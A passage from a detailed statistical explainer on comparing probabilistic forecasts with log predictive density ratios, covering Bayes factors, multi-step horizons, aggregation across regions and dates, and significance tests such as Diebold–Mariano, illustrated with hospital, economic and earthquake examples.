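Every factor on the right is a one-step predictive probability. Taking logarithms and subtracting the benchmark's from the rival's gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{LPDR}^{(1)}_{T+j-1}(R,B) = \ln \frac{p_R(y_{T+1}, \dots, y_{T+n} \mid y_{1:T})}{p_B(y_{T+1}, \dots, y_{T+n} \mid y_{1:T})}.$$

The right-hand side is the log Bayes factor for the test period. Adding the log Bayes factor for the training period gives the log Bayes factor for all the data.

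This requires Bayesian predictive distributions. A Bayesian model starts with a *prior*, a distribution over its unknown parameters, and revises it by Bayes' rule as data come in. Its forecasts average over all the parameter values that remain plausible. Many forecasters instead use a single best estimate of the parameters, and their one-step ratios do not add up to exactly this Bayes factor. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1984 result by Dawid that the ratio of the two kinds of total log score tends to one as the data grow. The two approaches can still give different LPDRs, because the LPDR is a difference between scores, and two large scores whose ratio is near one can differ by several nats.

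A Bayes factor has the same limitation as the expected ratio. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, note that in large samples the model with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence has the highest posterior probability (its probability given the data). That model need not be true. In the comparison of Poisson 10 with Poisson 15, the expected total after 100 weeks is 13.4 nats in the benchmark's favour. A total of that size turns even odds into odds of about 690,000 to 1 in favour of a model with the wrong mean.

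### Why longer horizons are different

*Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models* describes Bayes factors as the one-step special case of the LPDR. For longer horizons, the summed LPDR still compares forecasts fairly but is no longer a Bayes factor. A small example with three weekly counts shows this.

The benchmark forecast is always Poisson with mean 10. In the rival model, the counts are Poisson with a constant but unknown mean. The prior for that mean is a gamma distribution with mean 10 and shape 5, so the rival's first forecast is the negative binomial with mean 10 and size 5 from the surge example. Its later forecasts also use the counts already observed. The counts are 12, 25 and 25.

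| Week | Count | Rival's mean, one week ahead | One-step LPDR | Rival's mean, two weeks ahead | Two-step LPDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10.0 | −0.50 | – | – |
| 2 | 25 | 11.3 | +4.21 | 10.0 | +4.88 |
| 3 | 25 | 16.8 | +6.48 | 11.3 | +4.21 |
| Weeks 2 and 3 | | | +10.69 | | +9.09 |

The one-step total for weeks 2 and 3 is 10.69, so those two counts multiply the odds in the rival's favour by about 44,000. The two-step total for the same counts is 9.09, which does not correspond to any change in the odds. The chain rule requires the probability of week 3's count given the counts of weeks 1 and 2, but the two-step forecast for week 3 was made before week 2's count arrived. Multiplying the two-step probabilities therefore leaves out how the first surge would have changed the rival's forecast of the second.

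In Bayesian terms, a single two-step ratio is the factor by which the count two steps ahead, observed alone, would multiply the odds between the two models at the forecast origin. The sum of the log ratios from successive origins has no such interpretation, because the odds change from one origin to the next and the sum omits those changes.

### Pajor and colleagues' decomposition

Pajor, Osiewalski and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian ex Post Evaluation of Recursive Multi-Step-Ahead Density Prediction*, propose putting the missing movements back. Suppose the training data end at date $T$ and the forecaster has since seen $j$ more observations. Their measure adds the $s$-step ratio from that origin to all the one-step ratios since $T$:

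$$\text{LPDR}^{(s)}_{T+j} + \sum_{l=1}^{j} \text{LPDR}^{(1)}_{T+l-1}.$$

This is a true log Bayes factor for the $j$ observations already seen together with the one being forecast. Pajor and colleagues average it over all origins, from $j = 0$ to $j = n$. The average has two parts. The $s$-step part is the ordinary mean LPDR at that horizon, which they say on its own has "no direct Bayesian interpretation". The updating part comes from the one-step ratios and measures how the odds between the models shifted as the data came in.

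They illustrate this with an invented example of four forecasts, using base-10 logarithms. At date $T$ the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of model 1.

| Observations since $T$ | $s$-step Bayes factor, model 1 over model 2 | Bayes factor from updating | Resulting odds, model 1 to model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
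| Average of base-10 logarithms | +0.25 | −1.5 | −0.95 |

The $s$-step average is (−1 − 2 + 3 + 1)/4 = +0.25. This favours model 1, because Pajor and colleagues define the factor with model 1 in the numerator, although they write that it favours model 2. Model 1 is therefore better at the long horizon, but the updating part favours model 2 so strongly that the average log odds fall from +0.30 (2 to 1 for model 1) to −0.95 (about 9 to 1 for model 2).

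Pajor and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true model. Each of two simulated processes produced three related series of continuous values, of the kind economists use for unemployment, inflation and interest rates. Each series had 275 time points, the first 175 for training and the last 100 for testing. They compared the true model with five others at horizons of one to eight steps.

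| | Process with constant volatility | Process with changing volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Horizons at which the true model had the best mean $s$-step score | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3, 7 and 8 |
| Horizons at which another model was ahead | 5 to 8 | 4 to 6 |
| Winner's mean lead over the true model at those horizons | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.004 to 0.010 |
| Horizons at which the true model was first after adding the updating part | all eight | all eight |

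The true model's losses are consistent with the proof that the log score is proper. The "true model" in these tests had the right form, but its parameters had to be estimated from the data, so its forecasts were not the true distribution. With 100 test points, chance could also explain such small differences. In the first process, the model that did better than the true one at long horizons differed from it only in allowing volatility to change, so the two made almost the same forecasts. Seriously wrong models did much worse. One that omitted both long-run relations among the three series was worse than the true model by 0.134 at one step and by 0.545 at eight.

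Pajor and colleagues conclude that the combined measure is by far the more appropriate one for comparing models overall, since it ranked the true model first at every horizon. The longer horizons contributed little to that result. The updating part is the same at every horizon, and it averages running totals, whereas the $s$-step part averages single ratios. With 100 test points, the updating part should be roughly 50 times the mean one-step ratio. For the model without the long-run relations, 50 × 0.134 is 6.7, and the reported updating part is 7.022. A lead of 0.002 at eight steps is too small to outweigh the updating part of even the closest competitor, which was 0.220. In effect, the combined measure repeats the one-step comparison, in which the true model already ranked first for both processes.

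Which number to use depends on the decision. The one-step total is a Bayes factor, so it is the right number for judging which of two models is the more credible account of how the data arose. Hospital officials planning beds three weeks ahead need the three-step ratio, because it shows which model forecasts best at three weeks, even if that model is not the more credible one. Adding the updating part could lead them to choose the wrong model.

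## How are ratios added up over units and time?

Each ratio compares two forecasts of one count. The Japanese study by Kobayashi and colleagues covers 47 prefectures and 34 test weeks, which gives 1,598 ratios for each rival at the one-week horizon. A *cell* is one combination of unit, forecast origin and horizon.

Suppose there are $n$ units and $M$ origins, the first of them at date $T$. The sum over units at one origin is

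$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{LPDR}^{(s)}_{i,t},$$

and it shows which model did better across all units on that occasion. The running sum over dates for one unit is

$$\sum_{r=T}^{t} \text{LPDR}^{(s)}_{i,r},$$

which shows how far ahead the rival is in that unit by date $t$. The double sum covers every cell at one horizon:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=T}^{T+M-1} \text{LPDR}^{(s)}_{i,t}.$$

All three are called "total LPDR", so anyone publishing a total needs to state its range. Kobayashi and colleagues plot a total absolute error beside their total LPDR. The error accumulates from week to week, but the LPDR is summed over prefectures separately for each week. One rival model in their paper had a positive total LPDR throughout the test period, so it beat the benchmark every week. A positive running sum would be weaker evidence, because it can stay above zero long after the rival has started to do worse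 than the benchmark.

Totals grow with the number of cells. Dividing the double sum by $nM$ gives the mean per forecast, which can be compared between panels of different size. The exponential of this mean is the geometric mean of the probability ratios. A total of +80 over the 1,598 Japanese cells would give a mean of 0.050, or about 5 per cent more probability for the typical outcome. The same total over the 2,074 one-day cells of the Korean data (17 regions and 122 days) would give a mean of 0.039, or about 4 per cent more.

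Xu, Douwes-Schultz and Schmidt (2025), in *A Comparison Between Markov Switching Zero-inflated and Hurdle Models*, averaged the ranked probability score, a different score, in the same way. They forecast weekly cases of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in 159 districts of Rio de Janeiro from 101 forecast origins, so the mean for each horizon covers 16,059 forecasts. It is easy to get the divisor wrong by one. For example, the printed formula for interval coverage in Kobayashi and colleagues sums over 34 weeks but divides by 33.

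### Reading a running total

A chart of the running sum against time shows when the rival model did better or worse than the benchmark. The change in the line's height between two dates is the total for that period, and the slope is the average ratio per date. A jump is a single date with a very large ratio, and the final height is the total for the whole test.

In the surge example, the Poisson benchmark and its negative binomial rival both have mean 10. Over nine weeks with 12 patients each, the line falls by about 0.50 a week to −4.46. A tenth week with 25 patients raises it by 4.88 to +0.42. The line shows that the benchmark was slightly better in ordinary weeks and far worse in the surge, whereas the two models would look nearly equal from the final level alone.

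If the surge had come first, the line would have jumped to +4.88 and then drifted down to the same +0.42. It would have stayed above zero throughout, even though the rival lost nine weeks out of ten. Whether the line is rising or falling shows which model is doing better at a given time, regardless of whether the line is above zero.

McAlinn and colleagues drew such lines for five models of the US economy, with their own method as the benchmark. For forecasts one month ahead, all five lines fall gradually, then more steeply after the financial crisis of the late 2000s, so the benchmark's monthly advantage grew. For forecasts 12 and 24 months ahead, the lines also fall, except that the simplest model's line rises slightly just after the crisis. The simplest model forecast better than the benchmark during that short period, though its total stayed negative.

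A short rise in the cumulative ratio can also be a coincidence. In the Japanese data, the simpler models had positive ratios in July 2022, when patient numbers began to rise. Kobayashi and colleagues explain that these models had been forecasting too high before July, and that the rising counts happened to reach the levels they had forecast.

If the time axis shows forecast origins, jumps at long horizons appear well before the events that caused them. On a chart of 24-month-ahead forecasts, for example, a surprise in December 2008 appears at December 2006. Plotting each ratio at the date of its outcome puts the jump next to the event.

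Some papers plot each model's accumulated log score instead of the ratio. *Minnesota BART* (Lima, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) does this for forecasts of US economic series. The running LPDR is then the vertical gap between two models' lines. A quarter that is hard to forecast lowers every line, so only a change in the gap is evidence for one model over another. For the score itself, both *Minnesota BART* and *Achieving Shrinkage in a Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework* (Bitto and Frühwirth-Schnatter, 2018) cite *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns* (Geweke and Amisano, 2010), which compares five models of daily S&P 500 returns from 1976 through 2005.

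### Why units with large counts dominate

The plain double sum gives every cell the same weight, but the ratios in some units are much larger than in others. Suppose the benchmark forecast is Poisson with mean $m$, the rival's is Poisson with mean $1.2m$, and the count is exactly $1.2m$. The factorials cancel, and

$$\text{LPDR} = 1.2m \ln 1.2 - (1.2m - m) = 0.0188\,m.$$

The ratio is proportional to $m$, even though the benchmark makes the same percentage error for units of every size. The last column below repeats the calculation with two negative binomial forecasts that have the same means as the Poisson forecasts and a size parameter of 5.

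| Benchmark's mean | Count and rival's mean | LPDR, Poisson forecasts | LPDR, negative binomial forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0.19 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 120 | 1.88 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 18.8 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 12,000 | 188 | 0.088 |

With Poisson forecasts, one cell in the largest unit has as much weight in the sum as 1,000 cells in the smallest. If the counts really are Poisson, the large unit does hold that much more evidence. A Poisson forecast with mean 10,000 has a standard deviation of 100, so a count of 12,000 is 20 standard deviations away and nearly rules the forecast out. A count of 12, by contrast, is well within the usual range of a Poisson forecast with mean 10.

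Real counts in large units usually vary more than this. The negative binomial forecasts allow for a standard deviation of about 45 per cent of the mean in large units, so a 20 per cent error is well within the expected spread whatever the unit's size, and the ratio levels off below 0.09 as units get larger. A total that depends almost entirely on the largest units is therefore often a sign that at least one model's distributions are too narrow for those units.

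This probably applies to the Japanese comparison. All four simple models are based on Poisson distributions, and their 95 per cent intervals contained between 4 and 24 per cent of the counts. Tokyo and Osaka probably contributed far more to the totals than small prefectures did.

At the other extreme, a unit with almost no cases adds almost nothing to the total. In Saúde, one of the Rio districts studied by Xu and colleagues, 96.61 per cent of weeks had no reported cases. If a Poisson benchmark had a mean of 0.030 there and a rival Poisson model had a mean of 0.036, the log ratio for a week without cases would be −0.006.

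The dominant unit can outweigh all the others and change the sign of the total. Suppose that in each of 46 prefectures the benchmark forecasts 10 patients, the rival forecasts 12, and the count is 10. Each ratio is −0.18, and they sum to −8.1. In the last prefecture the benchmark forecasts 1,000, the rival forecasts 1,200, and the count is 1,200, so the ratio is +18.8. The total is +10.7, which favours the rival even though it did worse in 46 of the 47 prefectures.

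### Unit totals, shares, medians and weights

There are several ways to limit the influence of large units, but each also changes the question that the summary answers.

The safest approach is to report a total for each unit alongside the grand total, because whether the rival is better can vary a good deal between series. Lima and colleagues compared versions of a forecasting method that adds up many small decision trees. One version gave recent data more influence, another relied on only a few variables, and the baseline treated all variables alike. The version favoring recent data had the best accumulated log score for economic growth, the version using few variables had the best for the interest rate, and the baseline was generally ahead for inflation.

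A reader may want one number to summarise the 47 units, such as the share of units in which the rival had the higher total. This share does not reflect the size of the differences, so the worse model can win in more units, just as it can win in more weeks.

The median unit total describes a typical unit, and no single unit can dominate it. But like the share, it can miss rare large losses. In the ten-week surge example, the median weekly ratio is −0.50, although the sum is positive.

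Shares and medians also lose a useful property of sums, which is that the choice of benchmark does not affect the ranking. Suppose three models have these log scores:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefecture 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Prefecture 2 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Prefecture 3 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

Model A beats B in two of three prefectures, B beats C in two of three, and C beats A in two of three. The median ratio is +1 in each comparison, so ranking the models by the median is also circular. Each model's log predictive densities sum to −6, which correctly shows a tie.

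The total is still additive if we multiply the ratios of each unit $i$ by a weight $w_i$ before adding them up. A health ministry that cares more about some prefectures than others could weight them by population or number of beds.

Dividing a unit's ratio by its average past count gives a ratio per patient. In the Poisson example this is about 0.0188 for every size of unit, so a model improves its weighted total by reducing its percentage error. But small units add noise to the total. If the counts are Poisson with the rival's mean, the ratio per patient has a standard deviation of 0.063 when $m$ is 10 and 0.002 when $m$ is 10,000.

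The analyst must fix the weights before seeing the counts. Dividing each ratio by the observed count would make the score improper. If $q(y)$ is the true probability of the count $y$, the forecast with the best expected score would be proportional to $q(y)/y$, so a forecaster would get a better expected score by overstating the probability of low counts.

### Joint and single-unit scores

Neighbouring prefectures tend to have their surges together. A forecast can express this only if it is a *joint predictive distribution*, which gives a probability to every combination of counts. By the chain rule, its log score is

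$$\ln p(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \ln p(y_1) + \ln p(y_2 \mid y_1) + \dots + \ln p(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}).$$

The sum of single-unit log scores is $\ln p(y_1) + \ln p(y_2) + \dots + \ln p(y_n)$, with no conditioning on the other units. This equals the joint log score the model would get if it treated the units as independent, so the sum ignores any dependence between units that the model predicts.

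Suppose each of two prefectures has an even chance of a quiet week or a surge next week. The count in each is Poisson, with mean 10 in a quiet week and 20 in a surge. The benchmark model treats the prefectures as independent, while in the rival model either both are quiet or both surge.

For either prefecture alone, the two models give the same predictive distribution, an equal mixture of the two Poissons. Every single-unit ratio is zero, in every week, however long the test. The joint ratios are different:

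| Counts in the two prefectures | Sum of single-unit LPDRs | Joint LPDR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0 | +0.60 |
| 20 and 20 | 0 | +0.65 |
| 10 and 20 | 0 | −2.07 |

If the prefectures do surge together, the joint score will favour the rival over time. The difference matters to anyone who manages beds for both, because the chance of 40 or more patients in total is about 15 per cent under the benchmark and 26 per cent under the rival.

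The sum of single-unit scores is still proper, since no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. It is not strictly proper for the joint distribution, because any joint forecast with the right distribution for each unit gets the same expected score as the true one. Because the sum ignores dependence between units, the double sum of one-step ratios over units and time is a log Bayes factor only if both models treat the units as independent given the past.

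McAlinn and colleagues used the joint density of six economic series and found that a joint ratio favours all-round models over those that are good for some series and bad for others. In one-month-ahead forecasts, the highest-scoring of the five rival models had the smallest squared error of the five for only one series, wages.

Joint forecasts are harder to build for counts. Kobayashi and colleagues avoided a multivariate count model because such models are cumbersome to specify and fit. They instead sorted the prefectures into clusters and combined the simple models' forecasts using the same weights for every prefecture in a cluster. Each prefecture's forecast thus benefits from data on similar ones, but the total LPDR is still a sum of single-prefecture ratios, so it does not measure how well the forecasts predict that prefectures will surge together.

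The single-unit sum is the right measure if each prefecture plans its own beds, but the joint score is more relevant if prefectures can share them. A simpler alternative to the joint score is to treat the regional total as one more series and score its forecasts as well.

Dependence between ratios also affects how much evidence their sum provides. Forty-seven ratios from one national wave are not independent, so the standard error of their total is larger than it would be if they were.

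### Why horizons need separate totals

The five competing models in the study by McAlinn and colleagues are vector autoregressions, which forecast each series from past values of all six. They differ in which past months they use. The last column is the sum of the three published totals.

| Months used by the model | Total LPDR, 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead | 24 months ahead | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
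| Last month | −77.25 | −119.05 | −445.81 | −642.11 |
| Last 3 months | −31.00 | −366.85 | −462.48 | −860.33 |
| Last 12 months | −103.82 | −535.09 | −489.98 | −1,128.89 |
| 1, 6 and 12 months ago | −52.69 | −361.20 | −804.49 | −1,218.38 |
| 1, 3, 6 and 9 months ago | −34.22 | −463.46 | −808.31 | −1,305.99 |

The model that uses only the last month ranks fourth of the five at one month and first at both longer horizons. The model in the bottom row ranks second at one month and last at 24 months. Each horizon has its own version of the benchmark, but this shifts all five models by the same amount, so it does not change their ranking.

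Adding the results for the three horizons gives the same ranking as the 24-month results alone. The one-month results do not affect the order, because the best and worst models are only 73 nats apart at one month, compared with 416 at 12 months and 363 at 24. Someone who needed a one-month forecast and relied on the sum would choose the model that ranks fourth at one month. Similarly, in the Korean hospital data, two of the methods tested by Kobayashi and colleagues scored about the same one day ahead, but one tended to score higher at three and seven days.

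A sum over horizons also counts the same surprise several times. With weekly data, the count for 20 April is predicted by a one-week forecast from 13 April, a two-week forecast from 6 April and a three-week forecast from 30 March. An unexpectedly high count is likely to affect all three ratios.

### Scoring both models on the same cells

For every total so far, we have assumed that both models have a score in every cell. A missing score can change the result more than readers might expect.

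In the earlier example of ten weeks with one surge, the result changes if the benchmark's score for the surge week is missing. The rival's ten log scores add up to −31.22 and the benchmark's remaining nine to −21.20. The difference is −10.02, which makes the rival look much worse than the benchmark, although the full comparison was +0.42 in the rival's favour. Log scores for counts are never positive, so leaving some out makes a model's total look better than it should. Averaging does not solve the problem, because the benchmark's average then covers only the easy weeks.

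Comparing the models only on the nine weeks they share is fair for those weeks. But the total, −4.46, still has the wrong sign for the whole period, because the missing week was the one when the benchmark failed.

This pattern is common, since the cells most likely to be missing are often those with the worst forecasts. In the Japanese study, the ratio for an epidemic model that tracks susceptible, infected, hospitalised and recovered people is missing in some weeks because its predictive probabilities were too small for the computer to represent (underflow). Leaving out those weeks would make the model look better than it is. Computing the log score directly usually recovers cells lost to underflow, and should be tried before dropping them.

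If some cells are truly unavailable, such as weeks when a model made no forecast, the total should cover only the cells that all the models in the table share. The number of dropped cells, and their units and dates, should be reported next to the total.

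## How large must a total be to rule out chance?

Even when two models are equally good, one will almost always finish ahead by chance. Suppose weekly counts are independent and Poisson with mean 12, and the models are the two Poisson forecasts that tied earlier, a benchmark with mean 10 and a rival with mean 14.25. Their expected log ratio is zero. The weekly log ratio is $0.354\,y - 4.25$, which has a standard deviation of 1.23, so the total over 100 weeks has a standard deviation of 12.3 nats. The total will be more than 3 nats from zero about four times in five. At the usual 5 per cent level, only a total more than 24 nats from zero would be unusual.

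Yet 3 nats can be good evidence against a narrower hypothesis. If the benchmark were exactly the true distribution, the expected ratio of the two probabilities would be

$$\sum_y p_B(y)\,\frac{p_R(y)}{p_B(y)} = \sum_y p_R(y) = 1.$$

The running product of these ratios then behaves like the capital of a gambler who makes only fair bets. Ville's inequality, which *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) uses for its tests, says that the chance of this capital ever growing twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so a one-step total that reaches 3 nats at any time in a single series is evidence that the benchmark is not exactly right. It doesn't show that the rival is better, because the rival may be just as wrong, as in the example with means of 10 and 14.25. Since nearly every model in applied work is wrong, it is more useful to test the hypothesis that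 the two models have equal average scores.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano published the standard test of equal average accuracy in 1995, and it works with any score. For the log score, let $d_t$ be the LPDR at date $t$ (totaled over units if there are several), and let $n$ be the number of dates.

1. Compute the average $\bar d$ of the $n$ values.
2. Estimate their long-run variance $\omega^2$, which includes any correlation between dates. If there is none, this is the ordinary variance.
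3. Divide the average by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega/\sqrt{n}}.$$

4. Reject equal accuracy at the 5 per cent level if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The matching 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected ratio is $\bar d \pm 1.96\,\hat\omega/\sqrt n$. It is usually worth reporting because it shows how large or small the rival's advantage could plausibly be.

*Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests* (Amisano and Giacomini, 2007) develops a version for density forecasts. It multiplies each log-score difference by a weight chosen by the user, averages the products and divides the average by its standard error. With equal weights, the statistic has the same form as the one above. The weights are meant to focus the comparison on a region of interest, such as weeks with 35 or more patients. However, weights that depend on the outcome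 make the score improper, as dividing by the observed count does. If only counts of 35 or more have weight, a forecaster can score better by putting all the probability on those counts.

*Comparing Density Forecast Models* (Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu, 2007) describes the same comparison using Kullback–Leibler divergence. The null hypothesis (the hypothesis being tested) is then that both models are equally far from the true distribution.

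### Models and forecasting methods

Equal accuracy can refer to the models themselves or to the forecasts they produce after estimation. Suppose the counts are Poisson and we compare a negative binomial model with a Poisson benchmark. The Poisson is a limiting case of the negative binomial, so with the best possible parameters the two models are identical and the log ratio is always zero. In practice, the negative binomial has an extra parameter to estimate, and the error in that estimate makes its forecasts slightly worse on average.

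Tests following West's 1996 work on estimation error assess whether the models would be equally accurate at their best parameter values. In 2006, Giacomini and White proposed testing the forecasting methods instead. Their definition of a method includes the model, the estimation procedure and the amount of data used to fit the model, so estimation error counts as part of the method's performance. Comparing methods is the relevant test for a hospital choosing between two working systems.

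Giacomini and White's approach restricts the forecasters to a training window of limited length, as Choe and Ramdas note. In the negative binomial example, the estimation error shrinks as an expanding window grows, and the two forecasts converge. Their score differences then approach zero, and the usual normal approximation can fail. A sliding window keeps some estimation error in every forecast. The Japanese study by Kobayashi and colleagues used an expanding window, so Giacomini and White's theory does not directly cover it.

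Giacomini and White also test a stronger, conditional null hypothesis, that nothing known at the forecast origin predicts which method will score better. A rival might gain 1 nat whenever infections are rising and lose 1 nat whenever they are falling. If the two situations are equally common, the average log ratio is zero and the Diebold–Mariano null is true, but the conditional null is false and a forecaster could score better by switching between the methods.

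### Overlapping forecasts

The same unexpected events can affect neighbouring forecasts made more than one step ahead. For example, three-week forecasts made on 30 March and 6 April are for 20 and 27 April, so an unexpected outbreak between 6 and 20 April makes both less accurate. In general, $s$-step forecasts from neighbouring origins overlap by $s-1$ steps, so their ratios are usually correlated over at least $s-1$ lags. The correlation can last longer if a model stays biased for weeks, as the simpler models did in the Japanese study before July 2022.

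The long-run variance allows for this by adding the covariances between dates:

$$\omega^2 = \gamma_0 + 2\gamma_1 + 2\gamma_2 + \dots,$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the covariance between ratios $j$ dates apart. Suppose each three-week ratio is the sum of three equally important weekly surprises. Ratios one week apart then have a correlation of 2/3 and ratios two weeks apart a correlation of 1/3, so $\omega^2 = \gamma_0(1 + 4/3 + 2/3) = 3\gamma_0$. The correct standard error is 1.73 times the one that ignores the overlap, and an apparent $z$ of 2.5 is really 1.4.

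With real data, one has to estimate the covariances. Adding them with equal weight up to lag $s-1$ matches the theory, but in a short series the estimated variance can be negative. Newey and West's common alternative gives lag $j$ a weight of $1 - j/(L+1)$, where $L$ is the longest lag included. It never produces a negative variance, but it understates positive correlation. In the three-week example with $L = 2$, it gives $2.11\gamma_0$ instead of the true $3\gamma_0$, so a nominal 5 per cent test would reject a true null about 10 per cent of the time even in a fairly long series. A larger $L$ reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier.

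A block bootstrap is another way to estimate the standard error. The analyst draws blocks of consecutive dates at random, with replacement, until they form a series as long as the original, then computes its average. The standard deviation of the averages over several thousand such series estimates the standard error. Blocks should be longer than the overlap, and each date should include all its units, so that the resampled series keep the correlation between units as well as between dates. Neither method can make up for a short series. A series of 32 dates contains only about five separate blocks of six.

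### Testing the date totals

Correlation between units can matter even more. Suppose that in a panel the size of the Japanese one, with 47 prefectures and 34 weeks, the LPDR summed over prefectures averages 2 nats a week, for a total of 68 nats. Suppose also that the LPDR for a single prefecture and week has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats.

If all 1,598 cells were independent, a weekly total would have a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{47} = 3.43$. The standard error of the average over 34 weeks would be $3.43/\sqrt{34} = 0.59$, giving $z = 2/0.59 = 3.4$, which would seem to rule out chance.

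Now suppose that the ratios of any two prefectures in the same week have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of a weekly total becomes

$$47 \times 0.5^2 \times (1 + 46 \times 0.1) = 65.8,$$

and its standard deviation is 8.11. The standard error of the average rises to 1.39 and $z$ falls to 1.4. A difference this large would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.1 would be barely visible in a scatter plot of two prefectures, but there are 1,081 pairs of prefectures, and together they multiply the variance by 5.6.

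If the average ratio per cell stayed the same, about 64 weeks would bring $z$ to 1.96. Adding prefectures would raise $z$ only slightly, to no more than 1.57, because they would all share the same 34 weeks.

The simplest safe procedure is to add up the ratios over units for each date, then apply the Diebold–Mariano test to the series of totals. The ordinary variance of those totals already reflects any correlation between units, so there is no need to estimate 1,081 correlations. One of the panel tests that Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020) study in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* amounts to this procedure. They simulated panels in which the two forecasters were equally accurate and common shocks affected all units. The table shows how often two nominal 5 per cent tests rejected equal accuracy when there were 30 dates.

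| Number of units | Test treating units as independent | Test based on date averages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.9% | 6.0% |
| 50 | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 81.9% | 5.3% |

The test that ignores the correlation gets worse as the panel grows, because each extra unit shrinks its standard error but adds little information. The test based on date averages was less reliable with only ten dates, rejecting in 8.7 per cent of the simulated panels with 50 units.

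A total can be insignificant because opposite results in different units cancel out, so Akgun and colleagues also test whether accuracy is equal within each of several groups. They compared growth forecasts by the OECD and the International Monetary Fund for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016 and found no significant difference overall, or between the G7 and the other countries. They did find a significant difference after an algorithm had sorted the countries into two groups. But the algorithm used the same score differences as the test, so it was likely to produce groups with different results even if the two forecasters were equally accurate. Grouping units by something other than the results, such as region or population, avoids this problem.

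### Rare surges and short tests

The normal approximation behind $z$ is reliable only when the data include enough of the events that separate the models. In the earlier surge example, the negative binomial rival loses 0.50 nats in an ordinary week and gains 4.88 in a surge week. If each week independently has a one-in-ten chance of being a surge week, the rival gains 0.04 nats a week on average.

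A 34-week test has a 2.8 per cent chance of containing no surge and a 10.5 per cent chance of containing exactly one. With no surge, the rival loses by the same amount every week. With one surge, its $z$ is −2.1, which is still significant. The test will therefore find the worse model significantly better about 13 per cent of the time. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) calls a significant result with the wrong sign a type III error.

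*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) analyses this problem for prediction intervals and extreme percentiles. When the outcome falls inside both of two intervals, their scores differ only because of their widths, and the narrower one always scores better. The evidence against a narrow interval comes from outcomes that fall outside it, so the number of these misses is the effective sample size. With few misses, the Diebold–Mariano test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, whichever is better. The paper also examines 250-day tests of risk forecasts for seven stock indices, with about six misses expected in each test. Of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model, 18.4 per cent contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9 per cent of those that favoured the more cautious one.

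According to Coelho, the usual small-sample corrections do not remove this bias, but a version of the bootstrap that recomputes the standard error in every resample removes most of it. These results do not carry over exactly, because log scores differ in ordinary weeks too, but the surge example works in the same way. It is sensible to state how many surges a test period contained, because a significant result in favour of the narrower forecast means little if there were none or one.

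A more extreme problem arises if the ratios have infinite variance. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, simulated score differences with a true mean of zero, infinite variance and large values mostly on one side. In the worst case, a nominal 5 per cent Diebold–Mariano test rejected equal accuracy 71 per cent of the time, with both 1,000 and 100,000 observations. When large values were equally common on both sides, the rejection rate stayed close to 5 per cent, so the excess rejections come from the combination of heavy tails and skewness.

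Log ratios of count forecasts are often skewed, but their variance is usually finite. The log ratio of a negative binomial to a Poisson forecast grows slightly faster than the count, so its variance is finite if the counts follow, for example, a negative binomial distribution. The variance would be infinite if the counts had a power-law tail heavy enough to give them infinite variance.

Frederiksen and colleagues recommend subsampling as a remedy, which means computing the test statistic on every short block of consecutive dates and using the spread of those values in place of the normal distribution. In the worst case above, this still rejected a true null 50 per cent of the time with 1,000 observations and 15 per cent with 100,000, but it did much better when the tails were somewhat lighter. It is of little use for a 34-week series. Their rule would give only 27 overlapping blocks of eight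 weeks, so the critical values would depend on one or two extreme blocks.

### Many rivals

If seven rival models are all exactly as good as the benchmark and their results are independent, there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one will differ significantly from it at the 5 per cent level. In practice, the models are compared with the same benchmark on the same data, so their ratios are correlated and the chance will differ, but picking the best model still exaggerates the evidence.

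White's test (2000) and Hansen's refinement (2005) deal with this by testing all the rivals together. The null hypothesis is that no rival has a better expected score than the benchmark. In Hansen's version, the test statistic is the largest of the rivals' $z$ values, or zero if all are negative, and the analyst compares it with the values this maximum would take by chance. Resampling whole dates for all rivals at once preserves the correlation between them. Frederiksen and colleagues extend this test to differences with infinite variance.

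The test suits comparisons of several new models with a simple benchmark. It is less suitable when the new model is itself the benchmark, as it was for McAlinn and West. A failure to reject would then mean only that no rival was clearly better than the new model, which could easily happen in a short test. The claim that the new model beats every rival requires each individual comparison to be significant. No correction for multiple tests is needed, because one insignificant result defeats the claim.

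If there is no natural benchmark, the model confidence set of Hansen and colleagues (2011) is an alternative. It starts with all the models and removes the worst one at a time until a test no longer rejects the hypothesis that those left are equally accurate. The remaining set should include the best model with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. With little data the set will be large, which correctly reflects how weakly the data distinguish the models.

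### Information gain per earthquake

Seismologists have their own version of the paired test. Their forecasts often give an expected number of earthquakes for each cell of a map, and they treat the count in each cell as Poisson. If $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_B$ are the two models' expected numbers in a cell, the factorials cancel and the total LPDR over all cells is

$$\sum_{\text{cells}} y \ln\frac{\lambda_R}{\lambda_B} - (N_R - N_B),$$

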